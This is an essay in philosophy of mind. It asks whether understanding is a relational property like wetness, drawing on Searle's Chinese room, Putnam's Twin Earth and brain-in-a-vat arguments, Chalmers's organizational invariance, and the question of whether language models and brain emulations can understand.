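# Content externalism and whether understanding is a relational property, like wetness

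## Simulated rain, wetness and what thoughts are about

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a computer program is never enough for understanding. Near the end, he made a comparison that critics of machine minds still use. Nobody supposes that "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched", he wrote, so it is odd to suppose that a computer simulation of understanding understands anything.

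Real rain drenches people because it is a liquid and because it lands on them. If understanding resembles wetness in the second respect, then whether a system understands depends partly on its relations to things outside it, and nobody could settle the matter by examining the system alone. Content externalism, the view in philosophy of mind that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings, gives some reason to take this idea seriously.

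### Simulating a property and having it

Searle's main argument is a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside hand in stories and questions about them. He hands back the symbols that the rules prescribe, and the people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has followed the program and still understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the program has nothing more than he has in the room. The rainstorm comes up later, where he asks why so many people had believed otherwise and answers, in part, that they confuse simulating a thing with duplicating it.

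David Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness* (2026), gives a workable account of simulation. One system simulates another when people can answer questions about the second by observing and manipulating the first. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, does this because its parts are arranged in the same way as the planets. A weather model does it with numbers for pressure, humidity and rainfall, which the computer updates according to equations. The numbers track the storm, but nothing in the computer gets wet. What a system simulates also depends partly on its users. Reichert points out that the same equations describe a weight on a spring and a swinging pendulum, so a single running program can serve as a model of either, and no fact about the computer determines which one it really simulates. Having a property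 like wetness doesn't depend on users in this way, since a coat is wet or dry whatever anyone uses it to represent.

Some properties do come through a simulation intact, however. Reichert borrows an example from his colleague Shamil Chandaria: a computer that simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator can do the calculator's sums. It has no plastic case, but it calculates. So the rainstorm remark is a fair warning that a simulation does not automatically have the properties of its target, and it goes no further than that. Reichert is writing about consciousness, but the point holds equally for understanding. One has to find out whether understanding is more like the sums or more like the plastic, and to assume either answer is to beg the question. (David Chalmers's test for which properties a simulation reproduces is one attempt to do better than assume.)

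Searle would qualify even the claim that a computer does sums. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4", but on his account the "4" means four only to the people who read it. He holds that the computer follows rules for handling symbols, and that those symbols have no meaning for the computer. His objection concerns what symbols and thoughts are about, and what connects them to those things.

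### Two conditions on being wet

A coat is wet when there is liquid on it or in it. This sets a condition on material, which petrol and milk meet as well as water does, but numbers in a computer do not. It also sets a condition on relation, since a lake a mile away leaves the coat dry. (The sentence "water is wet" uses the word more loosely, to describe the liquid itself.) Simulated rain meets neither condition for someone standing beside the computer.

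When Searle explains why programs do not understand, he appeals to something like the condition on material. He says that water pipes and stones are the wrong kind of stuff, and that understanding is a biological phenomenon like lactation and photosynthesis. He allows that beings with a different chemistry, such as Martians, might also understand, and he calls this an empirical question. But someone could reject everything he says about material and still think that understanding has a condition on relation, or accept his view of material and think that nothing else is needed.

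A relational property is one that a thing has only because of how it stands to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the examples of being an uncle and being six metres from a rhododendron. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a test to help identify such properties. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, the ones they have purely because of the way they are in themselves, but they can differ in their other properties when their surroundings differ. If two coats match fibre for fibre, but one is out in the rain and the other is in a cupboard, only the first is wet. Some philosophers also use "relational" for properties that involve relations among a thing's own parts, such as having longer legs than arms, but here it covers only relations to something outside the thing.

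The result of the test depends on where one draws the boundary of the object. If the water soaked into a coat counts as part of the coat, a perfect duplicate must contain just as much water and will be just as wet. The same choice arises for a computer program, which one can consider alone or with the databases and instruments that supply its data.

Donald Davidson gave externalists another useful comparison, sunburn. Red skin is sunburnt only if the sun's radiation caused the redness, and skin reddened by something else could look the same in every detail. Yet the sunburn is only on the skin, so a property can depend on something outside a body without being located outside it. A coat stops being wet once the liquid has gone, but a sunburnt person who goes indoors is still sunburnt, because sunburn depends on a past relation to the sun. Anyone who claims that understanding is relational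 needs to explain whether it is more like wetness or sunburn.

### Twin Earth

The content of a thought, a word or an internal state is what it is about and how it represents that thing. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature is about water, and it is true if water is liquid at that temperature. Reference is the part of content that links a word or an internal state to a particular thing or kind of thing, as the word "water" is linked to water.

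Hilary Putnam's essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) gives the best-known argument against the view that a person's own mind fixes all of this, which most people would probably accept if they thought about it. The argument targets a pair of assumptions that philosophers had long held together. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, of a kind that does not require that anything exist outside the person. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, which is the set of things the word is true of. Together, these assumptions imply that two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things. Putnam described two people in the same psychological state who use a word for different things.

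Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth and where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes, seas and rain has a long, complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and cannot be distinguished from water at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Both men use the word "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, although nothing inside either man marks the difference.

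Putnam explains how a word could refer to H2O before anyone had heard of hydrogen. He starts from someone who points at a glass and says "this is water". The speaker conveys roughly that a thing counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people in the community call "water". It may take any amount of scientific work to establish whether two samples are the same liquid. So an English speaker in 1750 who came across XYZ might well have called it water, and would have been wrong.

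The example has a flaw. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes, the human body is mostly water, so Oscar's counterpart cannot be an exact duplicate of him unless the counterpart is also largely H2O. Putnam gave other examples that avoid this problem. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same, yet by "elm" he meant elms. On a planet where people used the two words the other way round, a molecule-for-molecule double of Putnam would mean beeches by "elm". The difference comes from other people, through what Putnam called the division of linguistic labor. Most people who wear gold rings, for example, cannot test for gold and rely on those who can.

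Putnam's argument concerns what makes a meaning the meaning it is. It leaves open where meanings are, if they are anywhere, so his conclusion that "meanings" just "ain't in the head" is strictly the wrong way to put it, as the example of sunburn shows.

Putnam's argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts. Oscar and his counterpart both say "Water is wet". Oscar's sentence is true only if H2O is wet, and his counterpart's only if XYZ is. If the sentences differ in this way, so do the beliefs they express. Both men would get wet in a downpour, since XYZ is also a liquid, but only Oscar would get wet with water. Saul Kripke had already argued that a name refers to its bearer partly through an external history, the chain of speakers who passed the name down from its first use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*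 dates this work to 1972. Burge (1979) added a social version, in which the content of a patient's beliefs about "arthritis" depends partly on how other people in the community use the word.

Content externalism, the general view behind these arguments, holds that content depends partly on the thinker's physical or social environment, present or past. Wide content can differ between two internally identical thinkers because their environments differ, as the content of "water" does between Oscar and his counterpart. Narrow content, if there is any, is the content that internally identical thinkers must share.

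Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts have any narrow content, which would not depend on the thinker's environment, and about whether they have any wide content, which would. Gabriel Segal holds that the examples fail to show that any content is wide. People once reasoned and acted on beliefs about phlogiston, which does not exist and so cannot have helped to fix what they thought. Segal suspects that beliefs about real substances explain behaviour in the same way. Jerry Fodor proposed a compromise in which Oscar and his counterpart share a function, a rule that yields thoughts about H2O given Earth as context and thoughts about XYZ given Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a rule is not content, because nothing in it is true or false without a context.

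None of this is yet a claim about understanding. Putnam did write that the two men "understood the term" differently, but one could reply that they understand it equally well and merely use it to talk about different liquids. Understanding is also relational in an obvious and uninteresting sense. Searle remarked in a note that "understanding" implies both having certain mental states and those states being true or successful, and whether a belief about the weather is true depends on the weather. Searle set truth and success aside and asked only what it takes to have the states. Externalism might have surprising implications for this narrower question.

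### A language model and an emulated brain

Two kinds of computer system make good test cases, because they sit at opposite ends of the problem.

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently. The developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Throughout this training, a model that works only with text encounters rain only through sentences about it. After deployment, users ask the model about their own affairs, and other software can supply it with search results, files or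 instrument readings and carry out commands it writes, such as sending a message or running code. The model can then answer a question about the weather in Leeds from the current reading of a rain gauge there.

Searle considered an early version of the idea that such connections might help. Some of his critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. He replied that they were already conceding that thinking is more than handling symbols, since they had added causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself back in the room, now inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

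An externalist need not find this decisive. In 1750 Oscar did not know what connected his word "water" to H2O, but on Putnam's account the word referred to H2O anyway. So the man's ignorance of the camera does not show that the camera makes no difference to what the symbols are about. But Twin Earth is not enough to show that the robot understands. Oscar and his counterpart are both thinkers already, and their surroundings settle which liquid they are thinking of. The robot's defenders need a further argument that surroundings could turn something that understands nothing into something that understands.

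The other case is a brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce the pattern of causal interaction among a brain's parts. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Searle's critics proposed a case of this kind, a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right Chinese answers, but Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Suppose that the emulated brain also has a simulated body in a simulated world, and has never had any other surroundings. (An emulation copied from a living person would have a past among real things, which might matter if content works like sunburn.) When the emulated brain goes through the activity that in a human being would be the thought that it is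 raining, it has the full organisation of a brain, but there is no liquid anywhere in its world. Nobody designed the deployed model's internal organisation to match a brain's, but the model is connected to a gauge with rain in it.

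## Chalmers's test for which properties a simulation reproduces

The emulated brain has a brain's organisation but no rain. A simulation could fully reproduce any property that comes with organisation alone, so whether the emulated brain understands anything about rain depends on whether understanding is such a property. Chalmers (2012) proposed a test for identifying these properties in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. He wanted to defend the view, attacked by Searle, that anything running the right program would have a mind.

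### From programs to causal topology

Chalmers first argues that a physical object implements a computation when causes and effects in the object follow the same pattern as the computation's rules. Suppose the computation describes a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again. A metal turnstile or an electronic circuit implements this computation if each state in the rules corresponds to a state of the object and the object reliably moves between states as the rules require. The rules also cover events that never happen. If nobody pushes the locked turnstile all day, it must still be true that a push would have left it locked.

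Searle later argued that his wall runs the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program. Chalmers requires more than a match that happens to occur. He describes a realistic computation as a list of components, with rules that fix each component's next state from the present states of all of them and from the input. If there are 1,000 components with ten possible states each, there are 10^1000 possible overall states. To run the computation, an object must be disposed to move from each of these to the next state the rules require, and there is no reason to think that a wall has this disposition.

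Causal topology is the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how their connections work. A list of components and rules captures this pattern exactly, so anything that implements the list shares the topology. In a computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron, a physical state stands in for each neuron, and these states change one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. These changes are physical events in the computer's circuits, which a program on paper lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a parody in which Chalmers makes the same point: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe.

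Chalmers lists five kinds of change that preserve causal topology:

- moving the system in space
- stretching, shrinking or distorting it
- replacing small parts with others that do the same job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip
- replacing the links between parts, as when engineers swap a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one
- any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction alone

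An organizational invariant is a property that a system keeps through any change that preserves its causal topology, the pattern of causal interaction among its parts. A simulation that shares its target's causal topology replicates the target's organizational invariants and only simulates its other properties.

Chalmers's test explains why simulating a pocket calculator reproduces its sums but not its plastic case. Even a weather model detailed enough to share a storm's causal topology would not be wet, because wetness is not an organizational invariant.

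### Digestion and flying

Most properties fail the test, as Chalmers acknowledges. If someone gradually replaces the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, the system eventually stops breaking down food and extracting energy, so it no longer digests. An aeroplane brought down to the ground keeps its causal topology but is no longer flying. A tube of toothpaste likewise stops being one if it is squashed into a ball or filled with peanut butter.

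For Chalmers's purposes any failure is as good as any other, but digestion and flying fail for different reasons. Digestion fails because of material, and the grounded plane fails because of position. These correspond to the two conditions on being wet. (Flying has a condition on material as well. A laptop running a flight simulator at ten thousand metres is in the air as luggage, and the simulated plane generates no lift. But the grounded plane shows that a change of position can remove the property by itself.)

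If understanding is like digestion, an ordinary computer is the wrong sort of thing to have it, and connecting the computer to a rain gauge would not help. If understanding is like flying, a computer might meet every requirement that understanding places on the system itself and still lack understanding because of where it is. That could be fixed without changing the computer's material. Searle's comparison with lactation fits the first view, while content externalism gives some reason to consider the second.

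Chalmers thinks that most mental properties pass the test, and he argues for this in two parts. The first concerns what he calls psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception. Following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, he holds that a causal role defines each of these: what causes the state, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Systems with the same topology have states with the same roles.

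The second part concerns conscious experience, which may have no such definition. If experience depended on material, a brain and its silicon counterpart could have different experiences. One could turn the brain into the counterpart by replacing a few neurons at a time. Two systems along the way would differ in less than a tenth of their parts and still differ in experience. One could then install the silicon version of those parts beside the neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change an experience of red into one of blue, but the person would notice nothing, because every functional state would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience does not depend on the material.

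Understanding seems to belong with belief and perception, so the argument from causal roles is more relevant here. According to that argument, systems with the same topology share their psychological properties, with the bracketed proviso "as long as their relation to the environment is appropriate".

### The exception for surroundings

The proviso reflects an exception that Chalmers states explicitly. He says that knowledge is not an organizational invariant, because a system that knows a fact stops knowing it when the system is moved to a place where the claim is false. Similarly, a woman who knows that there is milk in the fridge stops knowing it when her flatmate drinks the milk, though nothing in her brain has changed. Searle set aside this unsurprising kind of dependence when he ignored truth and success. Chalmers also extends the exception to belief "on some construals", namely the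 externalist ones, on which a belief's content depends on the environment.

Chalmers does not think this harms the case for artificial minds any more than it harms neuroscience. Computation has to supply only what the brain supplies, which is the internal contribution to a mental property. That contribution would include narrow content, if there is any, though whether narrow content would be enough for understanding is a separate question. Human beings have their full range of mental properties because of both their brains and their surroundings, and a computer might likewise have them because of its computation and surroundings.

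This reply seems right as a defence of artificial intelligence, but it establishes only parity between a brain and a computer with the same topology in the same surroundings. Both could still lack a property that depends on their surroundings, as two identical planes on the ground both lack the property of flying. The reply gives no reason to think that an emulated brain in a simulated world has everything that a person standing in the rain has, unless simulated surroundings can substitute for real ones, as Chalmers has argued elsewhere.

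### Twin Earth in a formula

The dependence is easier to examine in symbols. Let U be a system's understanding, T its causal topology and E its environment, and suppose that

U = f(T, E).

Leaving material out of the formula already grants part of Chalmers's view. Searle would want U = f(T, M, E), where M is the system's material. If the shorter formula is right, understanding is an organizational invariant only if changing E never changes U, so that f(T, E₁) = f(T, E₂) for any topology T and any two environments E₁ and E₂. One pair of environments with different results would refute this claim, which no number of matching pairs could prove.

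The first change on Chalmers's list is moving the system, which usually changes its environment. Unlike a plane's flight, which ends as soon as the plane lands, a thinker's thoughts need not change as soon as he moves. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth overnight, his word "water" would presumably still refer to H2O when he landed, because his past and his community on Earth had fixed its reference. So E has to include the system's past, as it would for sunburn, and the right comparison is between two systems with the same topology and different histories.

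Oscar and his counterpart are such a pair, if one ignores the water in their bodies. The content of a man's thoughts about what he calls "water" can be written as C = g(T, E), where T is his topology and E is his environment, including his history there. E₁ is Earth with Oscar's history, and E₂ is Twin Earth with his counterpart's history. According to externalists, g(T, E₁) is content about H2O and g(T, E₂) is content about XYZ. The two men have the same topology but their thoughts differ in content, so content is not an organizational invariant.

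Whether understanding also differs depends on what U includes. If U includes what each man understands by his word, it changes with C. If U includes only whether he understands the word, the natural answer is that both men do, and f(T, E₁) equals f(T, E₂).

That second answer does not show that understanding is independent of the environment. A coat hung in the rain on Earth and an identical coat hung in the rain on Twin Earth both get wet, so exchanging H2O for XYZ makes no difference to whether a coat is wet. Wetness is still a relational property, because a third identical coat kept in a cupboard stays dry. Both of Putnam's thinkers have spent their lives among lakes and rain. His example includes no thinker comparable to the coat in the cupboard, with the same topology but in an environment, E₀, that has never contained liquid of any kind. If understanding is relational, f(T, E₀) must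 differ from f(T, E₁), and Twin Earth provides no evidence about whether it does.

The emulated brain in its simulated world comes much closer to this comparison. By stipulation, it has the topology of a human brain, so only its surroundings and material differ from a person's. A language model differs from a person in both topology and surroundings, so if it fails to understand something, one cannot tell from that comparison which difference is responsible. Comparing a model that has access to a rain gauge with the same model without it is more informative. This still does not fully isolate the effect of surroundings, because the readings change the model's internal states as well as its relation to the rain.

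### Separating the system from its surroundings

All this assumes that one can specify T without mentioning E. Chalmers designs his account of computation to allow this. He defines a computation by its rules and states, without reference to what the states are about, because he thinks content is too poorly understood to base anything else on.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla favours a different approach, in which the contents of a system's states help determine which computation it is performing. Chalmers infers that, if externalism is true of those contents, only a system linked to the world could implement some computations. For example, a computation might be specified as adding up the litres of water in a set of gauges. A machine on Twin Earth that went through exactly the same physical steps would be adding up litres of XYZ, and so would be performing a different computation. A machine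 with no gauges would be performing neither computation.

All three machines could still share a causal topology in Chalmers's sense, so this does not refute his test. It does undermine the inference that if understanding is performing the right computation, it must be internal to the system. Whether it is internal depends on whether content helps to define the computation.

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, argues that the right level at which to describe a computing device's causal organisation depends on what the systems using it can discriminate. A rock might contain quantum states whose changes happen to mirror addition, but nobody could sell it as a calculator, because no customer could detect those changes. Egan is answering the worry that computation is everywhere, and she does not draw an externalist conclusion. Still, if a device's user is outside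 it, part of E helps to determine which description of T is relevant. This may matter little for brain mechanisms, because on her account their users are other neural processes, most of them in the same head. People and other software use a language model's output, so it is less obvious that one could choose the right description of the model without considering them.

### Harnad's furnace

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that Chalmers's test is sound for planes and stomachs but that Chalmers misapplies it to minds. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) accepts that a computer can model almost any causal process, but points out that a simulated furnace cannot heat a real house. A simulated heart cannot pump blood either, but an artificial heart can, even without living tissue, so Harnad does not insist that thinking requires biology. He suggests that it may require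 some physical properties beyond the pattern of interaction, though not necessarily the brain's, and calls this position "dynamism".

Chalmers already answers an older version of this objection, which used hurricanes, in his paper. He argues that a hurricane must involve wind and air, and temperature must involve particular physical quantities, but cognition has no such obvious requirement. Harnad replies that the requirement is not obvious because cognition is invisible to everyone except the one who has it. We can't look into a simulated brain and see that it lacks feeling in the way we can see that the simulated planets don't move.

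Harnad makes the same complaint about the switch between neurons and silicon. Chalmers stipulates that every functional state stays the same when the switch flips, so the person would report no change even if all experience had vanished. The lack of a report is therefore no evidence that experience has continued. This criticism seems fair. The switch argument persuades only people who already find it incredible that experience could change unnoticed. But the furnace example doesn't prove anything about minds either. Heating is one more property that fails the test, and Chalmers had already supplied several. To classify understanding with heating rather than with sums, one needs a reason that applies to understanding. Harnad's reason is that thinking involves feeling. He claims only that feeling could be a physical property in the way that heat is, which is enough to keep M in the formula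 as a possibility.

Harnad also argues that a system that could do everything a person can do would need sensors and moving parts, and an algorithm cannot be either of these, since a simulated eye catches no light. He doubts that the brain divides, as some people imagine, into a purely computational core with sensors and limbs attached. He thinks that most of what the brain does is sensing and moving, "through and through", though he allows that experiment will have to decide. If he is right, replacing a brain's real body with a simulated one would change the brain's abilities, so an isolated emulation has lost some of those abilities as well as its surroundings.

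### The robot reply

The robot reply is the proposal to put Searle's computer inside a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as in effect an appeal to wide content, since symbols inside the robot would get their meaning from causal connections with the things they are about. Searle answered that the robot's sensors would only give him more symbols to match.

This answer addresses only one way surroundings could matter, which is by acting on the system and changing its states. They could also help settle what a state is about without changing it, as they do for Oscar and his counterpart. So the fact that sensors deliver only symbols does not show that the symbols refer to nothing. An optic nerve, after all, delivers only electrical impulses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom the encyclopedia cites, argued similarly that the brain works by manipulating concentrations of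 neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves, so Searle's reasoning would imply that brains do not understand either. Searle can reply that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but then his argument depends on the material, and the point about sensors adds nothing.

Jerry Fodor conceded in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs. According to the encyclopedia, he also thought Searle had been too quick to conclude that no causal link would do just because a man in the robot's head is the wrong one. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were the right ones, and without an account of them the robot reply is more a research programme than a refutation. Tim Crane tried to make the reply more concrete by arguing that if Searle memorised the rules and then began to act among Chinese people, he would probably soon learn what the symbols mean.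 That is plausible, but Searle could already think and speak a language, so his success would not show that a system without either advantage could do the same.

Defenders of the robot reply must also say who understands, because the man in the robot plainly does not. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands, and the man is only a part of it. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know that a story was about hamburgers. Chalmers defends the systems reply by imagining a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny demon replaces each neuron and does its job. One demon then takes over its neighbour's work, and so on, until a single demon maintains the whole pattern with marks on paper. In his view, the understanding belongs to the pattern, and the demon shares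 in it no more than it would share the experiences of an ant that crawled into its skull. If he is right, the man's ignorance is irrelevant in both the room and the robot. The philosopher Georges Rey combined the two replies, noting that the isolated room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who can also see and act.

Searle considered an even stronger combination, a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute thoughts about the world to this robot, as long as one knew nothing more about it. He would stop doing so on learning that it ran on a formal program. But this robot has the right topology and lives among real hamburgers and real rain, so M is the only term in the longer formula that Searle can still object to. Someone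 who thinks understanding is relational can agree with Chalmers about the robot and still doubt whether the same simulated brain would understand the word "rain" if it had never had any contact with rain.

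## What a brain simulated inside a simulated world can think about

Suppose a brain emulation has spent its whole life in a simulated town. Simulated rain starts to fall, and the emulation goes through the activity that in a human brain would be the thought that it is raining. This thought might be about rain, about something in the computer, or about nothing. Putnam faced a similar choice when he wrote about brains in vats in 1981, six years after his essay on Twin Earth.

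### Putnam's brain in a vat

A brain in a vat has no body. Nutrients keep it alive, and a computer stimulates its nerves just as the world stimulates an ordinary person's. When the brain sends signals that would raise a hand, the computer gives it the experience of seeing a hand go up. Philosophers had mostly used the story to support scepticism, because no experience can prove to anyone that they are not such a brain, and such a brain seems to be wrong about almost everything. In *Brains in a Vat* (1981), Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was in one.

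In his version of the story, the brain stays in the vat from the beginning of its life to the end, and the machinery came into existence by cosmic coincidence. Without the coincidence, there would be engineers who had seen trees, and they might have linked the brain to trees indirectly through the program they wrote. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* reconstructs in several versions, runs roughly as follows:

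1. Nobody can refer to things of certain kinds, such as trees, without some causal interaction with them or with things in terms of which one could describe them.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such interaction with trees, brains or vats.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to vats. It refers to something else, if it refers to anything.
4. When the brain says to itself "I am a brain in a vat", it therefore means that it is a brain in a vat within the world of its experience, or something of that kind. This is false, because within that world it has a body and walks about.
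5. The same sentence is also false when an ordinary person says it.
6. So the sentence is false whoever says it.

Putnam considered the objection to the second premise that one particular vat keeps the brain alive, and the brain could not use any words without it. He replied that the brain's other words depend on the vat in the same way, so this dependence gives the word "vat" no special connection with vats.

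He suggested three things that the brain's word "tree" might refer to instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains them as trees "in the image", meaning parts of the brain's own course of experience; the electrical impulses that produce those experiences; and the features of the program that produce the impulses. "Vat" would work the same way. If the brain seems to see a vat in a laboratory, its word might refer to the vat as it appears in that experience, to the impulses that produce the experience, or to the part of the program that produces the impulses, but the brain is not floating in any of these.

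Philosophers still dispute whether the argument defeats the sceptic. Someone who accepts all six steps knows that her sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, but to conclude that she is not in a vat, she must also know what the sentence means. Anthony Brueckner objected that she may not know this, because for all she can tell she is speaking the vat-dweller's language. David Christensen replied that she doesn't need to know which language she speaks to use it. Only the first three steps bear on the emulated brain's thoughts about rain, and both sides can accept them. Those steps state a condition that reference has to meet, but they don't settle what the brain's words refer to, and Putnam left open that they might refer to nothing.

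### A lifetime and a single night

Putnam's argument does not apply to someone whose brain a surgeon moved into a vat last night. The second premise is false of her, because she has spent years among trees, hands and perhaps vats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, content externalists would say that her thoughts keep their old content "at least for a while". Her sentence "I have hands" still means that she has hands, and it is now false. If she says "I am a brain in a vat", she is right. Several philosophers therefore think that ruling out a recent transfer requires an appeal to the current state of medical technology, not an argument about meaning.

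*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) describes a man who was connected to a simulation yesterday. In the simulation, he flies to Las Vegas and gambles in a casino. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his idea of Las Vegas is anchored to the world in which he has lived most of his life. He is still right that he was born in Sydney and that there is water in the oceans. Chalmers contrasts him with someone who was created yesterday with apparent memories and placed in an equally new simulation. Although she could not tell her situation from his, she is mostly wrong about the past and mostly right about her present surroundings, because she has no real past for her ideas to be anchored to.

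### Chalmers's computational world

Chalmers argues that someone who had always lived in a simulation would be right about most things. He calls an artificially designed computer simulation of a world a matrix. In his view, to have always been in one amounts to three older ideas being true together, with the computation designed as a simulation. These ideas are that there is a level of computation beneath physics, as some physicists have proposed, that beings outside space and time created the physical world, and that minds are separate from the physical world and interact with it, as Descartes held in some form. If any of these turned out to be true, there would still be chairs, just as there were still chairs after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. A person who learned that she had always been in a matrix should therefore conclude that her chairs are made of bits, not that she has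 no chairs.

The brain in this story is outside the simulation. An emulated brain in a simulated world is part of the same computation as its surroundings, so the claim about separate minds no longer applies. Chalmers discusses this simpler case in a note and reaches the same conclusion, provided that computation is enough for a mind.

Chalmers agrees with Putnam that lifelong vat-dwellers could have true beliefs, but he does not think a causal theory of reference can show this. A causal connection may be necessary for reference, but it is not always enough. Chemists who spoke of phlogiston had plenty of causal contact with burning wood, yet the word referred to nothing. The vat-dweller's "tree" could fail to refer in the same way. Chalmers relies instead on what he calls structuralism, which is roughly the view that whether a belief about the external world is true depends mainly on the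 pattern of causes and effects in that world, and not on what underlies the pattern.

In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, Chalmers argues that physical theories true in an unsimulated universe are also true in a perfect simulation of it, because the theories describe structure and the simulation has the same structure. Similarly, he argues that photons are whatever plays the photon role, so in a simulated universe, where digital entities play that role, photons are digital entities.

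The same reasoning can extend to rain. In the simulated world, something falls from the clouds, fills the rivers and soaks coats, and all of this consists of patterns in a computer. On Chalmers's account, an externalist should treat this world as another Twin Earth, where the inhabitants' word "rain" refers to the stuff that falls around them. What people outside would call virtual rain is simply rain to the inhabitants, though they might one day discover what it is made of.

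The argument depends on the quality of the simulation. Chalmers thinks that if a designer saved effort by simulating tables, clouds and puddles but no molecules, the inhabitants would still be right about the puddles but wrong about the chemistry. If the designer simulated only one town, the inhabitants would also be wrong about distant places. The failure is more serious under what he calls the Chaos Hypothesis, in which a person's experiences are random and uncaused, and seem orderly only through an enormous coincidence. Nothing then explains why the experience of a dark sky is so often followed by the experience of drops on a window, and Chalmers accepts that the person has no external objects to be right about.

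Critics can object that structure leaves out space. Rain falls downwards, but nothing in the computer need be above anything else. Chalmers replies that words like "metre" and "square" may also depend on the environment. His student Brad Thompson imagined a Doubled Earth where everything is twice the size and "one metre" refers to what we would call two metres. If spatial words refer to whatever relations cause our spatial experiences, there can be spatial relations in a simulation too. Terence Horgan, whose objection Chalmers discusses in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, thinks a simulation does not meet the constraints on what could count as space. The two philosophers agree about what happens in the computer and how things look from inside, so observation cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how much the concept of space requires. Chalmers's view has some support from physics,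 where some researchers take seriously the idea that space emerges from something non-spatial.

### Getting wet inside the storm

Douglas Hofstadter had already discussed simulated storms in *The Turing Test: A Coffeehouse Conversation* (1981), a dialogue between three students. One student objects that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. Another replies that this depends on where one looks. The people watching the computer stay dry, but if the program also simulates people in the hurricane's path, whether anyone gets wet should be judged from their point of view.

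Searle's remark about the rainstorm is true of us, but a simulated coat does stand in the right relation to simulated rain, which lands on it and soaks in. Whether the coat also meets the condition on material depends on who is speaking. It has no liquid on it in our sense of the word, but the simulation's inhabitants use "liquid" to refer to the stuff in their rivers, and that stuff is all over the coat. Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that people in a matrix would be wrong to believe that germs cause disease. Chalmers answers that virtual germs really do cause virtual disease, through causal processes in the computer.

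Searle would still deny that the simulated people understand or feel anything, and if he is right, nobody is there to notice the rain. But Hofstadter's reply does show that we can't conclude there is no understanding inside the simulation just because the people outside stay dry. The reply doesn't apply to an ordinary weather forecast, which involves no simulated people.

### Hanley's deserts and cities

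Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, accepts that virtual objects exist, but he doubts that the words of someone in a simulation refer to things inside it as neatly as Chalmers needs. Chalmers holds that only some words change their reference there. A vat-dweller's "hair" refers to virtual hair and his "Tucson" to a virtual city, but words that Chalmers calls semantically neutral, such as "friend", "action" and "philosopher", mean the same inside as outside. Hanley suggests that neutral words pick things out by what they do, whereas words like "hair" and "water" pick things out partly by what they are made of.

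However, many more words look neutral, including "desert" and "city". Suppose a brain sits in a vat in Tucson, Arizona, and its simulated life takes place in a seaport. It believes it is not in a desert city. A proper name refers only to the individual at the other end of the causal chain, but a word for a kind also covers instances the speaker has never had contact with. If "desert city" is neutral, it covers Tucson, and the brain's belief seems true of the simulated world and false of the world outside. Hanley calls this predicament semantic strangeness. He thinks scepticism survives because nobody can tell from experience whether they are in it.

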